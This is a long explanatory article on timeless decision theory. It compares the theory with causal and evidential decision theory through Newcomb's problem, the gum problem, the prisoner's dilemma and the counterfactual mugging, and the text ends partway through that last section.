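# Timeless Decision Theory: Yudkowsky's Alternative to Causal and Evidential Decision Theory

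## Newcomb's problem and the two established theories, 1969 to 2008

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched in forum posts in 2009 and set out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Under TDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision, wherever someone runs or predicts that computation. Yudkowsky meant it to replace evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), two older theories that recommend the same action in nearly all everyday choices but conflict sharply in a few unusual ones.

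In both causal and evidential decision theory, an agent scores each available act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest score. The theories differ in which probability they use. Hardly anyone noticed that there was a choice until 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

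### The puzzle

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the problem. Nozick heard about it in 1963 from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

In Newcomb's problem, a Being offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-box") or only the second ("one-box"). Before you choose, the Being, which is very good at predicting people, has predicted your choice and filled the boxes. It put the million in the second box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box or to decide by tossing a coin. You know all of this when you choose. Later writers usually make the first box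 transparent and call the second "the opaque box". Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in the original, and that Nozick spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor and gave no percentage.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing compares expected winnings. The Being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with $1 million if you one-box and $1,000 if you two-box. The argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on the Being's accuracy. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every state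 the world might be in.

People who meet the puzzle tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Nozick thought they split about evenly. Readers who wrote to *Scientific American* after Martin Gardner described the problem in his column leaned towards one box. Nozick counted the responses in the first 148 letters and reported them in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine readers would one-box, 37 would two-box, five proposed ways of cheating, and 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or incoherent.

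Dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore should not study. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Dominance also depends on how the table's columns are defined. If they are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", as in Schmidtz and Wright, then one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Anyone who appeals to dominance therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of columns to the other, and EDT and CDT provide different reasons.

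### One formula, two probabilities

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes both theories as a single formula with one slot to fill. The value of an act *A* is the sum, over every possible outcome *O*, of the value of that outcome times the probability it has on the supposition that you do *A*:

EDT: U(*A*) = Σ P(*O* | *A*) × V(*O*)

CDT: U(*A*) = Σ P(*A* □→ *O*) × V(*O*)

V(*O*), the value of the outcome, is the same in both lines. P(*O* | *A*) is the ordinary conditional probability, or how likely *O* would look to you if you learned that you had done *A*. The box-and-arrow in the second line stands for the counterfactual "if I were to do *A*, *O* would happen", and CDT uses the probability that this counterfactual is true.

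Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences from the philosophical literature. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly right, since we know that somebody shot him. "If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else *would have*" requires a second gunman in waiting, which most people doubt. We judge the first by revising our beliefs to fit new information, and the second by imagining one event changed and asking what would have happened next.

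Richard Jeffrey published EDT's formula in 1965, and it was the theory most philosophers knew when Nozick wrote, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*. CDT grew out of the attempt to answer Nozick. Robert Stalnaker suggested the counterfactual formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon offered versions without counterfactuals, in which the agent averages over the possible arrangements of everything outside its influence. These versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem as the counterfactual formula.

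Now put in numbers. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice you make. Under EDT the two acts come out as follows:

One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin. For an agent who values money in proportion to its amount, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

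Under CDT the accuracy drops out. Let *p* be your probability that the opaque box is full. Your choice cannot change what the Being did earlier, so *p* is the same on the supposition that you one-box and on the supposition that you two-box:

One-box: *p* × $1,000,000

Two-box: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether *p* is 1%, 50% or 99%, as in the dominance argument. The formula gives this result because CDT lets the probabilities vary with the act only where the act makes a causal difference. Studying does make a causal difference, so CDT still recommends it to the student.

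The philosopher Isaac Levi noticed that the Being can be "right 90% of the time" even if far fewer than 90% of one-boxers find a full box. Suppose it predicts one-boxing for ten of 100 players and two-boxing for the other ninety, and 90% of the predictions in each group come true. Nine of the ten then one-box, but so do nine of the ninety, and only half of these 18 one-boxers find a full box. EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the choice, which a track record sorted by prediction does not supply. The standard calculation stipulates that probability.

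Those who two-box know that they will probably end up poorer. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) takes its title from the one-boxers' taunt and replies that a two-boxer would have been a thousand dollars poorer had he taken only one box. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and the wealth of one-boxers is no evidence that they chose well. Causal decision theorists can agree that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a habit of one-boxing, and an agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure would have the same reason to do so. But they deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

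Schmidtz and Wright make the answer depend on what the chooser knows. If they were sure that their choice had no influence on what was in the box, they would take both boxes. If they were unsure, and knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one. That is sensible advice for an actual game show, but it doesn't resolve the original puzzle, in which the choice has no influence by stipulation.

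### Seeing and setting

CDT depends on an account of what would change if an act changed. The tidiest one comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Yudkowsky built TDT from it. It uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first.

*Timeless Decision Theory* uses a sidewalk as its example. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The numbers that follow are made up. Half the days fall in the dry season. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days, and it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days.

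If you *see* the sprinkler running, that is evidence of the dry season, whose probability rises from 50% to 80%, so the probability of rain falls from 35% to 20%. If you *set* the sprinkler running yourself, you learn nothing about the season, and the probability of rain stays at 35%. Pearl represents your replacing the season as the sprinkler's cause by cutting the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph, fixing the sprinkler at "on", and recomputing only the variables downstream, wetness and slipperiness. He calls this operation an intervention and writes it as *do*(sprinkler = on).

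*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) represents Newcomb's problem as a graph in which the agent's predisposition is a common cause of its act and the contents of the opaque box. The predisposition affects the act directly and affects the contents through the prediction. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. An agent following EDT treats its act as an observation, which changes its probabilities for the predisposition and therefore for the contents of the box. An agent following CDT treats its act as an intervention. It removes the arrow from predisposition to act, so its probability that the box is full stays the same. In this notation, CDT uses P(*O* | *do*(*A*)) where EDT uses P(*O* | *A*).

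### The gum problem

Nozick already had an example that counts against EDT, which might otherwise appeal to anyone who wants the money in Newcomb's problem. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to conclude that he should therefore play baseball. The son's career makes no difference to who his father was.

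Philosophers have since produced many cases of this shape. In the best known, Skyrms's smoking lesion, a defect of the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Another version features King Solomon, and *Timeless Decision Theory* keeps the name "Solomon's Problem" for a variant about chewing gum. In the gum problem a gene makes people fond of gum and also gives them throat abscesses, which are often fatal. Gum itself protects the throat a little. These are the death rates:

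| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Abstain | 99% | 11% |

Chewing is safer in both columns. But suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and only 10% of abstainers do. Then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or 80.9%, of chewers die, compared with 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or 19.8%, of abstainers. (The paper's headline rates, 90% and 10%, cannot be right, since no mixture of the figures in its table yields them.) Chewers die about four times as often as abstainers, even though gum lowers the risk for everyone who chews it, because most chewers carry the gene.

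An agent who applies the EDT formula to these figures abstains, because learning that it had chewed would imply an 80.9% chance of death, against 19.8% if it had abstained. Under CDT, the probability *g* of carrying the gene is the same whichever act the agent supposes. Chewing then lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points if the agent has the gene and by 3 if it does not, or 3 + 7*g* points overall. This is positive for any value of *g*, so the agent chews. Nearly everyone sides with CDT here. Critics of EDT object that an agent who follows it is "managing the news", giving up a real benefit to avoid a symptom.

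### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have a reply, which Nozick partly anticipated in 1969 when he worried about his own example. If the gene works by giving the son a taste for scholarship, then *wanting* the academic life should be as much evidence about his father as choosing it would be. Ellery Eells developed the point in the early 1980s. The gene has to influence the choice somehow, presumably through a felt urge to chew, a "tickle". An agent who notices the urge already has evidence of carrying the gene, and chewing adds no more. The urge is then said to *screen off* the act. If 90% of people with the urge carry the gene, whether or not they chew, then for such an agent chewing means an 80.9% risk of death and abstaining means 90.2%, so EDT now recommends chewing gum.

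The same defence applies to Newcomb's problem, which is a difficulty for anyone who wanted EDT to win the million. There, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction. If the agent knows these by introspection, it already has whatever evidence its choice could give about the prediction. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever choice the agent makes, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence yields a version of EDT that recommends smoking in the lesion case and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

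Philosophers dispute how far the defence reaches. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know what it wants but not how those wants lead to a choice, in which case the choice is still informative. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps updating on its own deliberation. But even sympathetic accounts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, make an exception for a predictor who knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does, and Newcomb's Being may well be one.

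### Nozick's challenge

An agent following plain EDT one-boxes and doesn't chew gum, while an agent following CDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, two-boxes and chews. Many people would like to one-box and chew, which gives the best combined outcome in the two problems. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both.

Nozick once suggested a compromise, described on Arbital, that takes a weighted average of the evidential and causal values. With a weight of 5% on the evidential value, this average gives the popular answers, which are to one-box in Newcomb's problem and to chew in the gum problem. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has an evidential advantage of $799,000 and a causal disadvantage of $1,000, and after weighting the advantage is larger. In the gum problem, if half the population has the gene, abstaining has an evidential advantage of 61.1 points, but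 after weighting this is smaller than chewing's causal advantage of 6.5 points. However, if the sure $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is raised to $100,000, the same weighting favors two-boxing. The answers therefore depend on the size of the prizes, and the compromise provides no reason to treat a predictor differently from a gene.

Nozick had asked one-boxers for a reason of that kind. In both problems the act is a sign of some state of the world that it cannot influence, and one act is better whatever that state is. But he wrote in Gardner's column that nobody can settle a hard case just by finding an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers a parallel has to explain away the difference in clarity. He applied the same rule to the one-boxers among Gardner's readers who compared the puzzle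 to a game in which the human moves first, in full view. Yudkowsky quotes the challenge at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*. If it is right to follow dominance and chew the gum, one-boxers must explain what is different about Newcomb's problem that makes it right to ignore dominance and leave the $1,000 behind.

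## The 2010 paper: the argument for a new theory and how it chooses

Yudkowsky finds the difference Nozick asked for by looking at what an agent would do in advance. Suppose an agent following CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and can rewrite its own decision procedure today, before the predictor examines it. If it makes no change, the predictor will foresee two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty, and the agent will get $1,000. If it adds an exception so that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, the predictor will foresee one-boxing, and the agent will get $1,000,000. The rewrite is an ordinary cause of the money, so CDT recommends it.

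Nothing similar happens in the gum problem. An agent that resolves in advance to abstain keeps whatever gene it has and loses the gum's protection. A carrier who chews may wish for different genes, but has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding. Gibbard and Harper had written that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the case of Solomon. Yudkowsky replies in *Timeless Decision Theory* that even a CDT agent treats the two differently when it considers them in advance.

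### Reflective consistency

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not wish to replace its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that can edit its source code, but a person who regrets in advance being a two-boxer is also reflectively inconsistent. An agent can be trivially consistent if it values its procedure for its own sake, more than any sum of money. A CDT agent that cares only about the money is reflectively inconsistent on Newcomb's problem.

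EDT fails in Newcomb's Soda, a case Yudkowsky devised. Experimenters give you one of two sodas at random without telling you which. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When you choose an ice cream, EDT favours chocolate, with an expected $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla. Before you drink, however, resolving to eat a particular flavour is no evidence about which soda you will get, so EDT favours vanilla, with an expected $501,000 against $500,000. An EDT agent would therefore bind itself in advance to eat vanilla if it could.

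Nozick's weighted average cannot recommend both one-boxing and vanilla. The stakes here are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so any weighting that favours one-boxing there also favours chocolate here. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends, and three chose one box and vanilla. That is far too few people to establish anything about human psychology, but it shows that some people find the combination natural.

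A CDT agent has to change its decision procedure before the prediction, because it sees nothing to gain from changing once the box is full or empty. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to a rival proposal by Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky works out what a CDT agent would turn itself into at 7 a.m. It would follow TDT wherever its source code has a physical effect after 7 a.m., and CDT wherever the effect came earlier. If a predictor had scanned it at 6:59, it would still two-box. Self-modification therefore turns a CDT agent into a hybrid with an arbitrary cutoff time rather than a full TDT agent.

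The same blind spot can make a CDT agent pay to stay ignorant. Suppose that in 10% of cases the predictor waits to see what the agent takes, and only then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. In the other 90% it predicts as usual, without error. One-boxing now has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain, so a CDT agent that doesn't know which case it is in will one-box, and it will always get the million. Before the predictor moves, a friend offers to tell the agent truthfully which case it is in. If the agent listens, it will two-box in the 90% of cases where the predictor moves first, and its expected winnings will fall to $100,900, so it should be willing to pay almost $900,000 not to be told.

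### Which problems are fair

Wishing you had a different decision procedure doesn't always show that yours is wrong. In the Alphabetical Box, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A only if it expects you to choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. If you choose A because you have worked out that A is best, you find it empty. Anyone who weighs consequences would want to change themselves to choose alphabetically, but this is no argument for alphabetical order as a theory of rational choice, because the predictor simply rewards that way of thinking.

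Yudkowsky therefore applies his test only to decision-determined problems, where the only thing about the agent that affects its payoff is what it decides or would decide. One must be able to write down the steps that produce each agent's payoff, including any chance steps, without mentioning the agent's genes, beliefs or reasoning. Newcomb's problem qualifies. Its steps refer to the agent's decision twice, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the agent takes its winnings. Nozick's clause about people who toss a coin violates this condition, so Yudkowsky drops it and assumes that the predictor can foresee coin tosses too.

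CDT does best on action-determined problems, a narrower class in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. No agent can outperform a CDT agent on these. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows the payoff of each possible decision and makes the one with the highest payoff. No agent can outperform Gloria on these problems, and she never wishes she had decided differently. But she is defined only for decision-determined problems that she fully understands. TDT is meant to be a general theory that agrees with her on them.

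Yudkowsky also has to answer Lewis's complaint that Newcomb's problem is rigged to reward irrationality. Gibbard and Harper had already made this complaint in 1978, and James Joyce developed it in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. When Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her, Rachel says yes, but she envies Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Rachel reasons that, given the kind of person she is, the million was never there for her, and $1,000 was the most she could get.

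Yudkowsky replies that the predictor doesn't care how anyone reasons. Someone who takes only one box because that option comes first alphabetically still gets the million. Rachel wishes only that she were a person who one-boxes, but that depends on her decision, which she treats as something fixed, like a gene.

A more general objection is that decisions exist to bring about the effects of actions, so a problem that attaches other effects to deciding is no better than one that pays people to believe the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish driver finds you stranded in a desert and will spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $100 in town. You can't lie convincingly. Paying gains you nothing once you are in town, so a CDT agent wouldn't pay. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert.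 He has no views about rationality and only wants the $100. Real people can read one another's faces a little, and Yudkowsky argues that if their predictions depend even very slightly on your decision, CDT's expected values are slightly wrong. He concedes that a real driver would also react to other things, such as how easily someone blushes, so real cases are only partly decision-determined.

Yudkowsky claims to have shown that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones, but not that it is irrational. Rachel can accept this, since causal decision theorists already distinguish a profitable habit from a rational act. More evidence that the habit is profitable doesn't settle whether the act is rational.

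In a variant of the problem that Gibbard and Harper described, people see what is in the second box before they decide whether to take the $1,000. Nearly everyone who finds a million there then leaves the $1,000, although they could take it at no risk. Under both CDT and EDT, they should take it. Gibbard and Harper considered it absurd to leave the money, and concluded that any argument based on the wealth of one-boxers must be flawed. Yudkowsky accepts that people should leave the money. He argues that if we reject a new theory whenever its recommendations look foolish by the standards of the old one, we can never change theories.

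CDT's defenders can also question the choice of problem class, because CDT can do better than TDT in some games. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which you submit a program to play once against one of two TDT agents. They know your program's code but can't tell whether they are facing it or each other. With the commenter's payoffs, they do best to cooperate even if you submit a CDT program, which then exploits them and earns 6, while a TDT program would earn 5. So even a TDT agent would submit a CDT program, or change itself into a different kind of agent if it had to play in person. Yudkowsky replied that the game is outside the class TDT was built for, because the opponents respond to how your program reasons about them and not only to what it does.

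That is a fair reply, but it resembles the one causal decision theorists make about Newcomb's problem. Each theory is stable only on its own class of problems. The case for TDT therefore rests on two claims. The first is that TDT's wider class includes situations people actually face, such as the hitchhiker's, and the second is that TDT can handle them without doing worse on the problems CDT already gets right. The first claim seems strong to anyone who thinks other people can partly predict them. The second depends on how TDT works.

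### Two calculators

Suppose someone sends one calculator to Mongolia and another to Neptune, both set to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. You have inspected both machines transistor by transistor, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

In a causal graph, roughly, if neither of two variables affects the other and you know all their common causes, then whatever you still don't know about one must be independent of what you don't know about the other. This rule holds for dice rolled in the two places but not for the calculators. If their displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

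The graph is missing a node, which can't stand for a physical fact about the machines because you have inspected them completely. Yudkowsky adds a computation node, which stands for the unknown output of 678 × 987 and has arrows to both displays. If you then see 669,186 in Mongolia, you can infer the node's value, and from that the display on Neptune. The node represents your uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. This uncertainty behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, although the arrows don't mean that numbers physically act on the machines.

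A computation in this sense is fully specified, including its inputs, so it can have only one answer. An example is 678 × 987, as opposed to "multiply", whose answer depends on the inputs.

### The rule

An agent making a decision is also running a computation whose output it doesn't yet know. TDT gives that output a computation node, with arrows to the agent's physical act and to anything else that runs or predicts the same computation. The agent then intervenes on this node and not on the act. In words, it chooses as if setting the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation occurs. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a formula, which looks like this in the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT:

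TDT: U(*A*) = Σ P(*C* = *A* □→ *O* | *R*) × V(*O*)

*C* is the output of the agent's computation, and *R* is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. The agent calculates U(*A*) for each available act and outputs the act with the highest value. TDT differs from CDT only in the antecedent of the counterfactual, which is "if this computation were to output *A*" instead of "if I were to do *A*".

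The formula refers to itself, because *C* is the output of the computation that evaluates it. This could mislead an agent choosing among seven acts worth $1 to $7. After working out that the seventh is worth $7, the agent could reason about the sixth: "I always choose the best act, so if I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least $7." The reasoning is valid, but it gives the sixth act a false value. TDT prevents this by intervening on the output, which cuts the arrows leading into it. The agent then draws no conclusions about why it would have chosen the sixth act and considers only what would follow.

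### Andy and his copy

Yudkowsky makes Newcomb's problem concrete with Andy, a human whose mind has been uploaded to a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recorded announcement that the opaque box is already full or empty, and see what it chooses. If the copy one-boxes, they put $1,000,000 in the box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

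The graph has one computation node, with arrows to Andy's act and to the copy's. The copy's act determines what is in the box. Andy goes through the two possible outputs:

| Output of Andy's computation | Copy | Opaque box | Andy's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |

So Andy one-boxes, and he needn't believe that pressing a button at 8 a.m. physically affects the box. A CDT agent in his place would intervene on the 8 a.m. act alone, which means imagining that Andy takes one box while his copy takes two. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. A TDT agent also has to imagine outputs that its computation doesn't have, but it doesn't know which those are while it is still deciding.

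CDT agents also form odd beliefs about themselves. A CDT agent watching other people play will correctly expect every two-boxer to find an empty box, but it uses a different causal graph when its own turn comes. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. While deliberating, the agent may give its own box a 63% chance of being full even if it two-boxes. It would then accept a $100 side bet that pays five to one on a full box, and lose. It can avoid this by predicting its own choice before it decides, but a TDT agent doesn't need this correction.

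Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't involve an exact copy of the agent. A predictor might use a shortcut to reach Andy's answer, much as the young Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 without going through them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same output, one node can represent both computations. If the shortcut is only reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. At 90% accuracy this gives the same expected winnings as EDT, so the agent one-boxes. He describes the reasoning behind this arrow as "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal graphs were not designed to represent uncertainty about related mathematical claims.

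### The gum problem again

The gum problem has no predictor, so it isn't obvious why it needs a computation node. Yudkowsky starts by asking how the statistics could have come about. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who read the study would chew, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene run a simple evidential computation, which outputs "abstain", while carriers run a different one, which outputs "chew". The gene affects throat abscesses and which computation a person runs, but it doesn't affect the output of either computation, just as swapping one calculator for another doesn't change the value of 678 × 987.

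When the agent intervenes on its output, then, the probability that it has the gene stays the same. If half the population carries the gene and the agent knows nothing more about itself, the death rates in the paper's table give:

Output "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Output "abstain": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The agent chews, and the difference of 6.5 percentage points is the same as under CDT. An agent that knows it runs the carriers' computation, and so knows it has the gene, compares 89% with 99% and also chews.

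If the carriers' computation did output "abstain", all the carriers would abstain, so abstaining would tell you nothing about your genes. If you are a carrier, thinking that you probably wouldn't have the gene if you alone abstained means imagining that this computation has one output in your case and another in everyone else's.

This gives Yudkowsky a reason to treat a predictor differently from a gene, because in the graph the gene comes before the agent's computation and the prediction comes after its output. It also lets him accept the tickle defence in the gum problem, as he does in the reply to Drescher, without following Eells to two-boxing. You can know everything about a calculator's initial state and still not know its answer, and the predictor has foreseen the agent's answer.

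Lewis's complaint about the tickle defence still partly applies. The 2010 paper includes a graph for someone unsure which computation they run, but in his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky says that TDT as formulated doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own utility function.

### The missing algorithm

The paper's section on the timeless decision procedure is very short. Yudkowsky gives the rule in words, then says he will delay the formal algorithm because he wants to add some significant extra steps. These are related to ratifiability, Richard Jeffrey's proposal that you should choose an act only if you would still prefer it assuming you had finally decided on it. Yudkowsky says the best way to justify the steps is to walk through a problem that shows why they are needed. He then discusses free will and determinism, and the paper ends without the extra steps or the algorithm.

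For a recipe, the reader has to go back to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, written the year before. Its three-sentence version has these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of what you are uncertain about, including nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. Take into account what you know about the starting state of your own decision computation, so that whatever shaped that state tells you nothing further.
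3. Work out the consequences of each option by intervening on the node for your computation's output.

The post is more exact than the paper in stating plainly that the agent intervenes. The paper's rule uses expected utility "conditional upon" the computation's output, a phrase that could describe ordinary evidential reasoning, although the paper's worked example uses counterfactuals.

Neither text explains how to carry out the first step in general. In *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky estimates that a correctly drawn graph solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he has seen in the literature. But he admits that his account of how to draw one has gaps when computations depend on each other, are only loosely correlated, or reason about each other without running an exact simulation. The gum problem already requires such a judgement. Of two carriers, Mary asks whether Mary should chew and Norman asks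 whether Norman should chew. The paper counts these as the same computation because each of them could replace the name with "I". That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from any stated rule. In all the worked examples, a person draws the graph from the story before TDT is applied.

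## Two further tests: the prisoner's dilemma and the counterfactual mugging

Two people make a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, while only one does in Newcomb's problem and the gum problem. In the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that TDT can produce cooperation between the two players, even if they play only once.

Each player decides, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff. These are yours, and the other player faces the same table:

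| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if they defect, so it dominates. If *q* is your probability that the other player will cooperate, then under CDT the expected value of cooperating is 3*q* and that of defecting is 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always higher. Two CDT agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

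The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in the 1980s under the name "superrationality". He argued that two players who reason equally well about the same symmetrical problem should expect to reach the same answer. That leaves only two possible results, 3 each or 1 each, and a player who sees this will cooperate. A causal decision theorist can grant that the answers will match and still ask why that is a reason to cooperate, since one player's choice doesn't affect the other's.

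### Playing against a copy

TDT's answer is clearest when the other player is an exact copy of you. The graph is much like the one for Andy and his copy, with one computation node and arrows to both players' acts. If the computation outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and you get 3. If it outputs "defect", both defect and you get 1. So a TDT agent cooperates.

Yudkowsky's longer abstract describes this as a formal version of superrationality, but no section of the paper develops it. The sections that set up the formalism cover Pearl's graphs, Newcomb's problem, the gum problem and the tickle defence, and the prisoner's dilemma comes up only in an aside about a different game. Readers can use Andy's case to work out what happens against an exact copy, but have to look elsewhere for less similar opponents.

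Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, supplies the missing analysis. A TDT agent doesn't know how its opponent decides. It draws an arrow from its own computation to the opponent's act, because the opponent might be running TDT too, and adds a separate node for whatever else the opponent might be running. Altair leaves the payoffs as letters. With the payoffs above, suppose that the opponent runs your computation with probability *r*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *s* regardless of what you do:

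Cooperate: 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*s*

Defect: *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 + 4*s*)

Cooperating is better when 2*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *s*). The left side is what you gain by cooperating if the opponent shares your computation, and the right side is what you lose if they don't, each weighted by its probability. *r* has to exceed 1/3 if opponents who don't share your computation always defect (*s* = 0), and 1/2 if they always cooperate (*s* = 1). The more likely these opponents are to cooperate, the less inclined a TDT agent is to do so, because it gains more by exploiting them. If it knows that an opponent will cooperate regardless, *r* is 0, so it defects and gets 5 instead of 3.

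Altair thinks it is often reasonable to expect, with better than even odds, that your opponent will cooperate if you do. With these payoffs, those odds aren't enough to justify cooperating. If your opponent is equally likely to match your choice whether you cooperate or defect, the chance of a match must exceed 5/7, or about 71%, so people who think only somewhat alike would still defect.

EDT also favours cooperating with a copy, so this case separates TDT from CDT but not from EDT. TDT and EDT differ when something other than a shared computation links the players' choices. Suppose both players attended a briefing that may have made them suspicious. Under EDT, your own cooperation is evidence that the briefing was mild and that the other player will cooperate too, which gives you a reason to cooperate. A TDT agent intervenes on its output, which cuts the arrow from the briefing to that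 output, so it ignores this evidence.

None of this will persuade a committed two-boxer, who sees the copy as playing the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. But the dilemma shows that TDT's rule also gives an attractive answer in a game that nobody designed as a counterexample to CDT. That answer depends heavily on *r*, however, and Altair concedes that there is no algorithm yet for deciding where the computation nodes go or what probabilities to attach to them.

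### The counterfactual mugging

TDT does worse on a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov, a member of the forum where Yudkowsky was posting. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed heads. The predictor explains these rules and then tells you that the coin landed heads. You must decide whether to pay.

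Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Anyone who could commit in advance would therefore commit to paying. Once you know the result, however, paying only costs you $100.

Yudkowsky's formula for TDT weighs each output given *R*, what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. *R* now includes the fact that the coin landed heads. The graph still has an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but the prediction affects the money only on tails, and the agent has already reduced the probability of tails to zero. The same graph gives different answers before and after that step:

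| Output on being asked | Before learning the result | After learning "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

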